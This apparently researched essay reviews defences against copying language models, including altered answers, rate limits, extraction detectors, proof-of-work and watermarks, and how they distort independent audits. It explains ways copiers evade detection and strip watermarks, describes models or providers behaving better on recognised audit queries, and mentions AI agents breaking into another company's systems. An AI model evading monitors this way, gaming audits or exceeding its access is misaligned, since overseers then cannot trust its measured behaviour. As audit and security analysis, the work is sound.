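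Reinforcement learning can only reinforce solutions that the student sometimes finds. If a student solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, 100 attempts have about a 10% chance of producing a solution to reinforce. If training on copied answers raises its success rate to 2%, the chance rises to 87%. A defence therefore fails if the student still learns to solve such problems occasionally, because reinforcement learning can then make it reliable.

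However, their poisoning test was unlikely to reveal much lasting damage, because copying clean answers barely helped the student. It averaged 40.3% with reinforcement learning alone and 41.6% when it first learned from clean answers, a gain of only 1.3 points. Copying added 6.2 points for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, so repeating the poisoning test on that model would be more informative.

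Liu and colleagues compared antidistillation sampling with two related defences across different extraction methods. DOGe retrains the teacher so that its answers are poor training material, and Trace Rewriting edits the reasoning after the teacher has generated it. The defences' effects varied by extraction method, which is plausible because a copier who keeps only final answers loses little when a provider garbles the reasoning. The similarity scores need careful interpretation because even an undefended surrogate could score about zero in this part of the benchmark, which left a defence little to reduce.

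### How altered answers distort an audit

In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended that companies subtly alter the answers they give to customers they suspect of distillation. Most customers would still get unaltered answers. But an auditor who sends large, systematic batches of queries can look like a distiller, and would then be measuring altered answers that ordinary users don't get.

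Suppose a medical chatbot gives harmful advice on 2% of questions. An auditor sends it 10,000 questions, and after the first 2,000 the provider flags the account and starts altering the chatbot's answers. The first 2,000 answers include 40 with harmful advice. The other 8,000 would have included 160, but the number the auditor counts depends on what the provider changes.

| Change to the last 8,000 answers | Failures counted | Estimated failure rate |
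|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 2.0% |
| 10% of good answers become harmful | 984 | 9.8% |
| Half of the harmful answers become vague and harmless | 120 | 1.2% |
| Half of the harmful answers become harmless, and 1% of good ones become harmful | 198 | 2.0% |

In general, if the true failure rate is $r$ and the provider alters a share $s$ of the answers, turning good answers bad with probability $a$ and bad ones good with probability $b$, the auditor measures

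$$r + s\,[(1-r)\,a - r\,b].$$

Failures are rare, so even a small $a$ can outweigh the real rate. A larger audit makes this worse by narrowing the margin of error around the wrong estimate. With 100,000 queries and the 10% alteration, the estimate would rise to 11.6%, with a margin of error of only 0.2 points. In the table's last row the rate is correct, but no ordinary user would see 78 of the recorded failures, and 80 real ones are missing. A developer who used that list to fix the model would waste much of the effort.

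These defences can also distort comparisons between groups. If a lender's defence reverses a random 10% of decisions, a true gap of 20 points between men's and women's approval rates shrinks to 16, because reversals pull both rates towards 50%. The order of the queries can also create a false gap. Suppose the lender approves half of each group, the auditor asks about all the men first, and the defence then turns a tenth of the women's approvals into refusals. The auditor would report a gap of five points where none exists. Querying men and women in random order prevents this false gap, but random reversals would still shrink a real one.

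An auditor who trains a surrogate is worse off still, since the provider designed the alterations to spoil surrogates.

Providers already change what a customer's model sees without telling the customer. Libon and colleagues cite leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The code showed that the company's interface could insert descriptions of non-existent tools into the model's instructions to defend against distillation. An auditor studying how the agent chooses its tools would want to know about these insertions.

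### Getting auditors the real answers

A provider could register auditors' accounts and exempt them from altered answers, but it would then know which queries belong to an audit and could make the model behave better on those queries. Copiers would also have a reason to pose as auditors, as they have already posed as security researchers.

An undefended endpoint is a separate interface that returns the model's answers before any defence has changed them. It suits an auditor who wants to study the model itself, but an audit of the service also has to query the public version, because customers may receive poisoned answers, summaries or refusals. Anyone who stole the endpoint's credentials would get everything the defences were meant to withhold. The provider could reduce that risk by opening the endpoint only during an audit and capping queries at the number the audit needs.

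Neither arrangement is trustworthy unless the auditor can check that the public gets the same model. One way is to send similar questions through the registered account and ordinary customers' accounts, then compare the failure rates. If the normal failure rate is 2% and the provider spoils 10% of good answers, the rate rises to 11.8%, and about 100 questions per channel give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a difference between 2% and 4% with the same chance of success takes about 1,140 questions per channel, or roughly 11 from each of 100 volunteers. Each volunteer's account would look ordinary, but together they would resemble a coordinated attempt to copy the model. A regulator could authorise the test in advance and tell the provider only afterwards.

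The provider could also log every answer it alters and give the auditor the log after the audit. In the chatbot example, the auditor would discard the last 8,000 answers and use the first 2,000 to estimate a failure rate of 2.0%, with a margin of 0.6 points. This would work only if the log were complete, which the auditor could test by checking whether the answers marked as unaltered match those the volunteers received.

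## Rate limits, identity checks and detection of suspicious traffic

A provider can also restrict who receives its answers and how many, without altering the answers themselves. A rate limit caps the number of queries an account may send in a given time. Identity checks make it harder to open extra accounts, and detectors flag queries that resemble an extraction campaign. All three measures can also hinder auditors.

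### What a rate limit does

Someone with $k$ accounts, each allowed $r$ queries a day, needs $Q/(kr)$ days to make $Q$ queries. The table assumes a limit of 1,000 queries a day.

| Task | Queries | With one account | With 1,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a 100-feature lending model that returns probabilities | 101 | under a day | under a day |
| Show that a failure is rarer than 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 30 days | under a day |
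| Measure a gap between two groups to within 1 point | 38,400 | 39 days | under a day |
| Copy a neural network with 100,480 parameters | 3.0 million | 8 years | 3 days |
| Collect as many answers as the campaigns Anthropic described | 16 million | 44 years | 16 days |

The limit doesn't protect the lending model at all. It would stop a large campaign that used one account, but those campaigns used about 24,000 accounts, enough to send all 16 million queries within a day. To spread those queries over a year, the provider would have to limit each account to about two queries a day, which few paying customers would accept.

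An auditor working under their own name usually has one account, so the limit determines how precise the audit can be. Suppose the auditor wants to show that a chatbot gives dangerous advice less than once in 10,000 questions. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen questions produce no failure is $(1-p)^n$. The auditor can rule out that rate with 95% confidence once this chance falls to 5%, which happens at

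$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Ruling out failure rates above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 questions without a failure, or 30 days at 1,000 a day. If one failure turns up, the auditor needs about 47,400 questions in total to support the same claim. In a week, an auditor can send 7,000 questions, which would rule out only rates above about 1 in 2,300 even if every answer were safe.

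Meanwhile, a chatbot that answered a million such questions a day and failed once in 10,000 would give dangerous advice 100 times a day. The provider might also update the model during the month, so the early answers would no longer describe the system customers use. Extra accounts would speed up the audit but also make it look like a copying campaign.

### How detectors work

Detectors examine many queries together because a single query rarely reveals that someone is copying the model. PRADA, an early detector for image classifiers that Juuti and colleagues published in 2019, measures the distance from each new query to the nearest earlier one. For ordinary customers, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. A copier who creates inputs by altering earlier ones by a fixed amount produces a spike at that distance, and PRADA raises an alarm when the distances no longer fit the curve.

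The method works badly on text. When *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) applied it to language model queries, the method flagged 51.6% of ordinary users and 49.0% of copiers, which is about as accurate as random guessing.

Their own detector compares a batch of new queries with past traffic. An encoder turns each query into a list of numbers, so that the detector can score how similar any two queries are in meaning. It then calculates a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), whose square is

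$$\text{MMD}^2 = S_{\text{new}} + S_{\text{old}} - 2\,S_{\text{between}},$$

where $S_{\text{new}}$ and $S_{\text{old}}$ are the average similarities within the new batch and within past traffic, and $S_{\text{between}}$ is the average similarity between the two.

Suppose past queries have an average similarity of 0.3 to one another. An ordinary new batch has the same average similarity, both within itself and with past traffic, so its score is 0.3 + 0.3 − 2 × 0.3 = 0. A copier who asks only about medicine might send queries that average 0.5 among themselves but 0.2 with past traffic, which gives a score of 0.5 + 0.3 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. The provider can set the alarm threshold without examples of attacks by comparing batches of past traffic with one another and picking a score that 95% of these comparisons stay below.

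The researchers tested batches of 1,500 queries on 14 combinations of copying and ordinary traffic.

| Copier's share of the batch | Batches flagged |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

A copier is harder to detect when their queries make up a smaller share of a batch, because the signal is proportional to the square of that share. At 5%, the 0.4 in the example becomes 0.001. Random variation halves when the batch size doubles, so if a copier halves their share, the provider needs batches four times as large to compensate. In tests on five of the combinations, the detector caught 74.4% of batches with a 5% share when each batch held 1,500 queries, but only 1.2% when each held 100. Anthropic says that one reseller mixed copying traffic with unrelated customers' requests, which dilutes the signal.

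The provider also needs past traffic free of copiers' queries to calibrate the detector. When Liu, Guo and Dong made copiers' queries 5% of the traffic treated as ordinary, the false alarm rate rose from 1.1% to 62.7%, and the detector caught only 0.3% of new batches that also contained 5% copiers' queries. A provider may have no clean traffic to use if copiers have been querying its model unnoticed for a year.

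### Copiers who send ordinary questions

In one test, the copier chose Wikipedia-based queries that looked more like the film reviews the target model usually received. This lowered detection at a 5% share from 84% to 70%, but it also reduced the surrogate's fidelity from 78% to 70%. The copier faced this trade-off because it started with Wikipedia text instead of real film reviews, which would not have needed disguising.

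In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, SeqKD copied a model using questions taken mostly from real conversations, while QEDKS generated its own. The researchers tested three detectors on batches of 50 queries. The third, SEAT, looks for unusually similar pairs of queries.

| Detector | SeqKD batches flagged | QEDKS batches flagged | Ordinary batches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0% | 100% | 0% |
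| PRADA | 5% | 0% | 25% |
| SEAT | 5% | 100% | 0% |

The false alarm rates are very uncertain because there were only four ordinary batches. A detector that wrongly flagged half of all ordinary batches would still have about a 6% chance of flagging none of these four. The evidence for a difference between the two kinds of copier is much stronger, since each sent 20 batches. Larger batches would help detect SeqKD only if its questions differed somewhat from ordinary traffic.

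It is less clear whether copiers lose anything by sending ordinary questions. SeqKD's surrogate was two points more accurate than QEDKS's when both copied a Llama model, but almost six points less accurate when both copied a Qwen model. For image classifiers, Shafran and colleagues found that adding other images to data like the target's own had little effect. The most useful queries for a copier may therefore be the hardest for detectors to recognise.

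Better detectors can't solve this problem in every case. *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (Karchmer, 2023) considers defences that analyse the distribution of a client's queries, with the aim of letting honest clients use the model freely and stopping clients who are trying to reverse engineer it. Karchmer proved that no such efficient defence can do both for models that a polynomial-size decision tree can compute, if a problem from cryptography is as hard as it seems.

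That problem is called learning parity with noise. Someone secretly picks some positions in a string of bits. For each random string, they report whether the number of ones in those positions is odd or even, but they give the wrong answer at random, say 10% of the time. Simple algebra would reveal the positions if every answer were correct, but Karchmer assumes that the errors prevent even an algorithm with subexponential running time from finding them. A copier can use this difficulty to hide carefully chosen queries inside ones that look random to the provider. The copier knows the secret positions, so they can work out the answers to the hidden queries from the provider's responses.

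The theorem means that a provider can't be sure of catching every copier by watching queries alone. It doesn't provide a practical attack on a language model, which is far more complicated than a small decision tree. Karchmer extended the technique to some unevenly distributed inputs, but only for simpler models whose input features are independent. A loan applicant's age and income, for example, are not independent. The theorem doesn't rule out defences that use other information, such as payment details, or that restrict honest customers too.

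Even a perfect detector of suspicious queries would leave attackers free to send ordinary ones, so it would protect a model only if ordinary queries were not enough to copy it.

### Making informative answers cost more

A provider could require more computation from customers for answers that reveal more, without deciding who is a copier. Dziedzic and colleagues (2022) proposed this in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*. The customer's computer has to solve a puzzle before it can read the answer, typically by finding a number that a scrambling function turns into a binary string starting with $k$ zeros. Finding one takes about $2^k$ attempts, so each extra zero doubles the work, but checking it takes only one. The provider sets the difficulty using differential privacy, a mathematical method for measuring how much an output reveals about the data behind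 it.

Dziedzic and colleagues report that the scheme multiplied copiers' computing effort by up to 100 and regular users' by at most two. If an answer normally takes 0.1 seconds, regular users would wait up to 0.2 seconds and copiers up to 10. At 10 seconds each, the 20 million synthetic images that one copier needed in Shafran and colleagues' comparison would take over six years of computer time, though 1,000 computers could finish in under three days. The copier with 3,000 realistic images might face only a regular user's delay and finish in ten minutes. An auditor looking for rare failures deliberately sends unusual inputs, and so could face as long a delay per answer as the first copier.

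*Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes copying a model more expensive by increasing the number of queries it takes. Once a detector flags an account, the system adds random noise to the scores that account receives, rather than pricing individual queries. The provider sets a target accuracy for the account, and Caliber calculates the noise from the typical gap between the model's two highest scores. In tests on image classifiers, the resulting accuracy was within about 1% of the target on average.

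Wang and colleagues measured how many repeated queries it takes to average this noise away, using an image classifier set to keep 75% of its accuracy. Without the defence, the surrogate scored 60.5%.

| Queries per image | Surrogate's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 54.3% |
| 4 | 56.9% |
| 8 | 59.2% |
| 16 | 60.4% |

They judge that a usable copy takes four to eight times as many queries as before, and a nearly undamaged one 16 times as many. When each image always received the same noise, 16 repeats left the surrogate at 50.3%. The copier could still send slightly altered versions of each image. Wang and colleagues proved a minimum number of repeats for recovering the scores of a single input, but not for copying a whole model.

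On multiple-choice exam questions, three small language models gained between 3.1 and 7.0 points by training on a larger model's undefended scores. When the defense reduced the larger model's accuracy to 75% of its original level, the smallest student gained 2.3 points and the other two did slightly worse than before training. Caliber has not been shown to work on free text, where noise in every word choice could ruin an answer.

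Unflagged customers get normal answers, so the main harm is to customers the detector flags by mistake. In the exam test, the larger model's accuracy fell from 72% to 53%, and an auditor with a flagged account would have reported the lower figure. Wang and colleagues argue that providers can flag accounts more readily because a mistake no longer leads to a ban. But flagging more accounts would give more honest customers bad answers, and they may not realize that anything is wrong, as they would if they were banned.

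### Identity checks and shared signals

Providers can see a customer's account activity as well as the text of their queries. In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended watching for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage, subscriptions with unusually heavy use, and traffic on the scale of a large business. They also asked model providers, cloud platforms and resellers to compare activity to recognise campaigns spread across several services.

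Some of this was already happening in February, when Anthropic said it had built tools to detect coordinated accounts and was sharing technical indicators with other AI laboratories, cloud providers and authorities. Shared payment methods and synchronised timing had helped it connect the accounts it attributed to DeepSeek. Other companies had sometimes seen the same actors on their own services. But SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that competing laboratories have no established mechanism for sharing at the level the agencies want. The advisory doesn't specify who should organise this sharing or what legal protection the companies would need.

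SecureWorld reports that the agencies' detailed measures include access controls and rate limits, but identity checks are not among their three main recommendations. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) includes stronger account verification in its own list of measures. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and startups.

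Identity checks work best alongside a rate limit, because the limit determines how many false identities a copier needs. At 1,000 queries per account per day, collecting 16 million answers in 30 days takes 534 accounts. If each false identity cost $100, the copier would spend about $53,000. Lowering the limit to 100 queries a day would raise the total to about $530,000, but an auditor with one account would then need 300 days to send 30,000 queries.

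Someone copying a model may not need false identities. According to SecureWorld, the advisory describes StepFun as spreading its queries over a pool of employees' accounts. Those employees are real people, so a check that only confirms a customer's identity might let them through. Resellers' accounts can also hide who is sending the queries.

### Who is wrongly flagged

A detector with a low false alarm rate can still flag many honest customers. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to copiers, and its detector catches every copier but wrongly flags 0.3% of the other accounts. It would flag 1,000 copiers and about 3,000 honest customers, so about three out of four flags would be false alarms.

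Auditors are probably more likely to be flagged than the average customer. The 0.3% in Liu, Guo and Dong's tests came from ordinary queries similar to those used for calibration. Their detector responds to unfamiliar text, whatever the sender's motive, and an auditor's test questions may differ from everyday traffic as much as those of someone copying the model. Auditors may also open a new account and use it heavily from the first day. As eSecurity Planet notes, large businesses can produce some of the same signals, so high volume alone doesn't prove that a customer is copying the model.

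SecureWorld reports that the agencies' advisory recommends that providers tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when the answers they receive have been changed, but not tell suspected copiers. A provider can do this only if it knows who the evaluators are. It can easily identify an organisation with a testing contract, but independent researchers and journalists often have no such contract. They may also want to keep an investigation secret from the company, and passing an identity check under their own names could reveal it.

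If companies share signals about suspicious traffic, a researcher wrongly flagged by one might lose access to several. Safe harbours, which protect good-faith researchers from suspension or legal action, would help only those the provider recognises as researchers. A large business can usually ask its account manager to restore access, while a freelance reporter may have to rely on an appeal form.

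## Watermarks and other ways to trace a copy

Boenisch (2020) notes in *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks* that a watermark does not prevent theft, but it can help owners identify stolen models. If each customer receives a different mark, it can also show who took the model. Such evidence could support a lawsuit or sanctions, and the risk of discovery may deter some copiers. But someone has to be able to query the copy to check for the mark, so an owner can't check a surrogate that a company keeps for internal use.

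### Planted wrong answers

Szyller, Marchal and colleagues (2019), in *DAWN*, describe a system for classifiers that gives wrong answers to fewer than 0.5% of queries. A surrogate trained on the answers memorises the wrong ones along with the right ones. The system works as follows:

1. It combines each input with a secret key to compute a number that nobody without the key can predict.
2. If the first half of the number is below a threshold, it changes the answer.
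3. The second half determines which wrong label to return, so the same input always gets the same answer.
4. The owner records the wrong answers each customer received. If a suspicious model appears, a judge puts the same inputs to it and counts how many of the wrong answers it repeats.

Suppose a customer sends 20,000 images to a classifier with ten labels and gets 100 planted wrong answers. An independent classifier that is 90% accurate and spreads its errors evenly would repeat about one of them. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (2021) reports experiments in which small image surrogates repeated 92% to 99% of the planted answers.

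The set of planted wrong answers can also identify the customer whose queries trained the surrogate. This is harder if the copier uses many accounts. At 670 queries per account, the average in the campaigns Anthropic described, each account would receive only about three planted answers, so the owner would first have to link the accounts. Honest customers get planted answers at the same rate as copiers.

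An owner can also build the mark into the model, for example by training it to give a chosen wrong label whenever an image has a small white square in the corner. But a copier who sends only ordinary images never sees the wrong label, so the surrogate doesn't learn to give it. In *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020) found that such a network uses largely different neurons for marked and ordinary images. Their method trains the network to represent the two kinds of image similarly, so a surrogate that learns the ordinary task also learns part of the mark. Surrogates gave the chosen label on more than 38% of marked images on average, compared with less than 10% for earlier methods. That was enough to claim ownership with 95% confidence after fewer than 100 queries, and the target model's accuracy fell by less than one percentage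 point on average.

### Marks in text

A language model can carry a statistical mark in its choice of words. Before each word, the system uses a secret key and the last few words to divide the vocabulary into favoured and unfavoured words. It then raises the logits of the favoured words, so the model picks them more often. Anyone with the key can count them. If a text has $T$ words, $G$ of them favoured, and the favoured list contains a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary, then

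$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)T}}$$

is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds chance.

In a 200-word text with half the vocabulary favoured, chance alone would give about 100 favoured words, with a standard deviation of 7.07. If the text has 125, $z$ is 25 / 7.07, or about 3.5. Unmarked text would score this high about once in 5,000 times, a p-value of 0.0002.

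A surrogate trained on marked text learns a weaker version of the same preference. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) call marked text radioactive because it contaminates models trained on it. If a surrogate chose favoured words 51% of the time, a tester would need about 31,000 words to get the same p-value of 0.0002.

They trained a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters on 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers written by Llama-2-chat, and varied the share of pairs that were watermarked. The table shows the share required for each strength of evidence.

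| Tester's access to the suspect model | Owner has a record of the text the copier received | Owner has no record |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | p below 10⁻³⁰ with 1% marked | p below 10⁻⁵ with 5% marked |
| Queries only | p below 10⁻¹⁰ with 1% marked | p below 10⁻⁵ with about 10% marked |

The query-only test took roughly 10,000 queries. A record of the copier's queries helps because the owner can repeat them, and they are the most likely to reveal what the surrogate memorised.

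The test wrongly flags models that never trained on marked text if it counts repeated phrases as evidence. The tester prompts the suspect model with marked text, and the model may repeat phrases from it. When Sander and colleagues left these repeats in, the query-only test gave an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰ for models that had never trained on marked text. When they counted each phrase once and ignored phrases from the prompt, the average was 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

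### How well the marks survive

A mark is harder for a surrogate to inherit if it depends on more of the preceding tokens. In a test where all the training text was marked, Sander and colleagues got a p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁴ when the mark depended on one preceding token, 10⁻¹⁰ with two and 0.04 with four. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about a billion possible pairs and 10¹⁸ sequences of four, so a surrogate rarely sees the same four tokens often enough to learn which tokens the mark favours after them.

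Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, tested SynthID-Text, a watermarking scheme that Google uses in its Gemini chatbots. When the watermark depended on two preceding tokens, they could not detect it in a million tokens of a surrogate model's output.

They also studied deliberate removal of the mark, either by rewriting the text before training or by counteracting the learned preference afterwards. The second approach left the surrogate's benchmark scores about as high as before. Pan and colleagues conclude that it removes the mark thoroughly, but their figures suggest that a faint mark remained. In one setting, the p-value fell from 0.10 with 10,000 tokens to 0.01 with 30,000. If that trend continued, 100,000 tokens would give about 0.00002.

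Marks from different providers can also interfere. When a surrogate learned from two teachers with different marking schemes, the p-value for one mark rose from about 10⁻²⁸ to 10⁻⁸, and for the other from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.003. A developer that copied from several American companies at once, as the NSA, CISA and FBI allege, might weaken the marks unintentionally.

The October 2026 benchmark by Liu and colleagues tested three marking schemes against three extraction methods, and the marks often failed to survive training. With the scheme from Sander and colleagues, the SeqKD surrogate had a p-value of 0.32 after training on marked answers and 0.36 after training on unmarked ones. The SODA surrogate had a lower, more suspicious p-value without the mark (0.03) than with it (0.18). These failures are unsurprising, because the benchmark used only 1,000 answers and a four-token window. More worryingly,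 a QEDKS surrogate trained on unmarked answers had a p-value of 0.00000003, which would normally count as overwhelming evidence of copying. Repeated phrases might explain this false alarm.

Rewriting the marked answers before training also made the surrogate worse:

| Answers used for training | Accuracy | Similarity to the target's text |
|---|---|---|
| Marked, not rewritten | 58% | 0.38 |
| Paraphrased | 56% | 0.17 |
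| Translated into French and back | 49% | 0.09 |

Paraphrasing reduced accuracy only slightly, so it would hardly deter a competitor, but it would hurt a copier who needs fidelity. The experiment can't show whether paraphrasing removes the watermark, because the surrogate had no clear watermark to begin with.

### Comparing a suspect with the original

A lineage test compares two models' behaviour to determine whether one derives from the other, and it needs no mark. The simplest version asks both models the same questions and measures how often they agree. But unrelated models also agree whenever both are right. If each answers 80% of the questions correctly, they must agree on at least 60%.

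A better test uses inputs on which only related models agree. In one fingerprinting method for image classifiers, the owner trains some copies of the target and some independent models. The owner then searches for altered images that the target and its copies misclassify in the same way but the independent models don't.

Liu and colleagues tested a lineage method for language models called DuFFin, using 508 multiple-choice questions. The target was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct.

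| Model | Copy of the target? | Agreement with the target |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No | 71% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | No | 55% |
| QEDKS surrogate | Yes | 47% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | No | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, the surrogates' starting model | No | 28% |
| SODA surrogate | Yes | 25% |
| SeqKD surrogate | Yes | 25% |

The copy agreed more with the target than with the other model in only two of the 12 possible pairings. Guessing would get six right on average. The comparison is a little unfair because three of the four other models come from the target's developer. But even when the other model was Mistral, which comes from a different developer, only one of the three copies agreed more with the target.

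### False accusations

An accuser may also cheat. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies schemes in which an owner registers a set of inputs with unusual labels, and a judge later checks whether a suspect model gives those labels. A dishonest accuser can register adversarial examples that fool most models trained for the same task. An innocent model then gives the registered labels and looks like a copy. Requiring the accuser to register the inputs before the suspect model exists doesn't help, because the examples also fool models trained later.

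False claims succeeded against all six schemes tested, including DAWN and entangled watermarks, when the judge set the threshold midway between the typical scores of copies and independent models. They also worked against Amazon's Rekognition face-analysis service. In one test of entangled watermarks, an independent model gave 88% of the registered labels, when the threshold was 37.5%. A stricter threshold stopped the false claims for only one scheme, and it also makes real copies easier to hide. *FIT-Print* (2025) reports the same weakness in fingerprint tests, which put no mark in the model.

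The judge can defend against this by training several independent models and rejecting any claim that would also identify them as copies. For some schemes, the judge, rather than the accuser, can choose the inputs. That is impossible with DAWN because the inputs come from customers, so the judge would need proof that the customer sent them, such as digitally signed requests.

As a similar precaution, owners of text watermarks should register their keys before they see the suspect's text. An accuser who tried 5,000 keys on an innocent 200-word text could expect to find one that, by luck, marks 125 of the words as favoured.

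Even a genuine match doesn't prove deliberate copying. Sander and colleagues point out that people hired to write training examples sometimes use ChatGPT, so a developer could train on another company's marked text without knowing it.

### Marking what auditors receive

A provider that gives auditors fuller answers than the public gets could mark each auditor's text with a separate key. If the text later leaked, the provider could find out whose copy it was. In Sander and colleagues' setup, about 100 tokens of marked text gave a p-value of one in a million. With 20 auditors, the provider would have to try 20 keys, which raises the chance of a false match to at most one in 50,000.

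Tracing the leak is much harder if the only evidence is a model trained on the text. An audit with 10,000 answers of 200 tokens each produces 2 million tokens. That would be about 14% of the training set in the experiments by Sander and colleagues, which is enough to detect, but only 0.002% of the 120 billion tokens that MiniMax may have collected from Claude.

Szyller and colleagues designed DAWN to give the same answer to the same input whoever sends it. Two auditors who ran the same standard test would receive the same wrong answers, so the provider couldn't tell which auditor a leaked copy came from.

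Like other altered answers, planted errors can distort an audit, mainly when failures are rare. If a model fails once in 1,000 queries and DAWN changes 0.5% of its answers, the auditor would count about six failures per 1,000 instead of one. The provider could fix this by using a separate key for each audit, committing to it beforehand and revealing it afterwards. The auditor could then identify and discard the answers DAWN had altered, and the provider couldn't pass off real failures as planted ones.

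Text watermarks mostly affect phrasing, but they can change a one-word decision. The watermark that Sander and colleagues used multiplies the odds of a favoured word over an unfavoured one by about 20. Suppose a lending chatbot approves each man with a probability of 60% and each woman with a probability of 40%. If every prompt ends with the same words, the watermark favours the same words at the start of every answer. If it favours "approve" but not "refuse", approval rates rise to 97% for men and 93% for women, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 4. The provider can avoid this by leaving such decisions unmarked. But if ordinary customers receive the same watermark, its effect is part of the service and the auditor should measure it.

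### Checking whether a model was distilled

Regulators could use these tests to check a claim that one company distilled another's model. The results would not depend on the accuser's own account records, which Anthropic, for example, did not publish.

Such a test is itself a black-box audit, with the same weaknesses. A company that recognised the regulator's queries could answer them with a different model. Thousands of prompts in another company's style might be easy to recognise, so the regulator would do better to spread them over ordinary accounts. If the regulator can obtain the weights, it can run the stronger test without alerting the company. Where a developer has published the weights, anyone with the watermark key can run it. The key should stay with the regulator, because a suspect could use it to remove the mark.

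The regulator would also need to run the test on comparable models known to be innocent, since the benchmark's false alarm shows that a tiny calculated p-value isn't always trustworthy. The four used in the DuFFin experiment would be too few, because an innocent suspect would have a one-in-five chance of scoring higher than all of them by luck. Reducing that chance to one in 100 would take 99 innocent models, which are hard to find now that so much online text comes from chatbots.

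## How audit quality depends on depth of access

A regulator looking for a watermark gets stronger evidence from a suspect model's weights than from queries alone. Researchers disagree about how far this holds for other audits, and therefore about how much a company should have to reveal.

### The case for looking inside

Casper and colleagues argue that queries can show that a model has a failure but can't show that it has none. A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone could test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains one particular string of eight lower-case letters. There are about 209 billion such strings, so an auditor who tries 30,000 of them has a one in seven million chance of finding the right one. The objection applies much less to average behaviour. If a model answers 30,000 ordinary questions without a failure,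 the rule of three gives 95% confidence that its failure rate on such questions is below 1 in 10,000.

Internal access can provide some evidence that a failure is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by adapting its answers to their politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, the model would be unlikely to behave this way. But a classifier can miss information that the activations contain, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect.

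Casper and colleagues also warn that query results can mislead. A model may pass a simple statistical test for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased, and a developer who knows the test can correct the answers it covers and leave the rest unchanged. An auditor who sees a refusal can't tell whether it came from the model or from a filter around it. They think a poor audit can be worse than none, because it gives the public and regulators unjustified confidence and discourages further scrutiny.

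### The case for queries as the minimum

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare four things an auditor might examine: the training data, the training procedure, the untrained architecture and the trained model. Only the trained model provides direct evidence about the system that people use. The other three don't determine how that system behaves, because the same data and methods can produce models that differ in accuracy and fairness. They conclude that every auditor should at least be able to query the trained model.

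*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes a recent investigation in which outside researchers couldn't even query the main model involved. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices with seven agreed questions to answer.

A black-box test still works after a developer changes the model's design, so a regulator can standardise it and repeat it cheaply. Black-box audits also carry less risk, because each further level of access brings the auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system, which could harm the company's business or help attackers exploit weaknesses.

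Queries reveal nothing about a developer's intentions or working practices, so Cen and Alur don't claim that they are always enough for an audit. Around 2017, Facebook's ranking system began giving emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists later found that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who had seen the training objective might have questioned the weighting much earlier.

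How much access an auditor needs beyond queries depends partly on who has the burden of proof. A company benefits from revealing as little as possible if the law presumes that its system complies until an auditor shows otherwise, but it has a reason to offer evidence if it must prove compliance itself. For New York City's hiring law, which requires comparing selection rates between groups, Cen and Alur see no clear need for more than queries, provided the auditor knows the right test population.

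The paper goes too far in saying that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice". A provider can falsify its answers, and the paper lists protection against manipulation as a problem for future work.

The two positions are closer than they seem, because a minimum level of access for every audit can still be too little for a rigorous one. But neither paper measured how much an audit improves with each level of access.

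### Measuring the trade-off

Goyal, Cen and Ho did so by replacing the human auditor with a small neural network, which they call a probe. It receives information from the target model and estimates the quantity being audited. They varied three resources:

- access, from the model's output alone, through its raw scores or log-probabilities, to its hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output;
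- data, meaning the number of queries;
- compute, meaning the number of parameters in the probe.

They trained probes for every combination of these resources, tested them on unseen cases, and ran each combination 64 times. The results can be drawn as a contour map, where each curve joins combinations that give equally good audits. If a curve runs from high access with few queries to low access with many, the auditor can trade access for queries. If it runs parallel to the query axis, extra queries don't improve the audit.

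| Task | Models audited | Queries | Probe parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the demographic parity gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detect falsified answers | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detect lies | 4 language models | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | about 1,200 to 30,000 |

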